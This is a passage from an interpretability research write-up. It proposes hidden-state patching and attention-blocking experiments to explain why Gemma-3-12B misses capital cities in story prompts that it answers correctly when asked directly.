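A weak signal seems the best explanation for Gemma's losses on capitals, apart from those due to the ambiguous template. It fits both the training experiments and the comparison between questions that name the relation and questions that don't. The evidence is indirect, however, because the training experiments used newly learned facts and no stories. Competing cues could explain why larger models don't always do better, but the stories contain little that points away from the right answer.

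The explanations can also combine. If the story signals only weakly that a capital is wanted, the model is more likely to answer with a famous city in the same country. The wrong answers would give a quick indication of which problem is more common. Answering "Sydney" for Australia would suggest a weak signal, while answering with a city from one of the solved examples would suggest a wrong link or interference from those examples.

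### An experiment on the failed pairs

Liu and colleagues analysed only the models' outputs, and Feng and Steinhardt traced how their model processed prompts that it nearly always answered correctly. SLAQ's internal comparison included failures, but its prompts asked for every fact directly. To find out why Gemma-3-12B misses a capital in a story that it can name when asked directly, researchers would need to change its hidden states on the failed pairs.

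They could start with current countries to avoid the problem with Texas, and keep only the pairs that fail consistently. The table shows a change for each explanation, using a story in which the model should send Alex to Nairobi but doesn't.

| Possible cause | Change while the model reads the story | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak link to Kenya | At "the country's", insert the state from a version that has "Kenya's" there | The answer becomes Nairobi |
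| Weak signal for the capital | At the last position, insert the state from a direct question about Peru's capital | The answer becomes Nairobi, not Lima |
| Competing cues | Stop the last position from attending to the character's name and the solved examples | The answer becomes Nairobi |

The state at "Kenya's" comes before the words "political capital", so it can supply the country before the model has worked out an answer to the request. The question about Peru can supply the signal but not the answer. Its state has to come from a layer where the relation has reached the last position but the country hasn't. If the answer becomes Lima, the layer is probably too late. Both prompts should also end in the same words, or the swap might only change the final token, which accounted for much of the layer 4 effect in Pythia.

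Any of these changes might tip a close decision toward the right answer without addressing the cause. The researchers should therefore measure how much more likely Nairobi becomes, and compare this with the effect of random states and of blocking attention to randomly chosen words. They should also make the same changes to stories the model already gets right. In *Legible Failures*, steering left between 64% and 97% of each model's right answers intact, so a method that corrects some capitals may make the model get others wrong.

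A version with two travellers in different countries would test linking more directly. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a suitable method. At the name in the question, it subtracts the average state for one pair and adds the average state for the other. If the model gets the story wrong because it has selected the wrong traveller's country, this change should lead it to the right capital.

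If none of these changes helps, the assumption that the model enriches "Kenya" equally well in both formats may be wrong. Copying the state at "Kenya" from the direct question into the story would test that.
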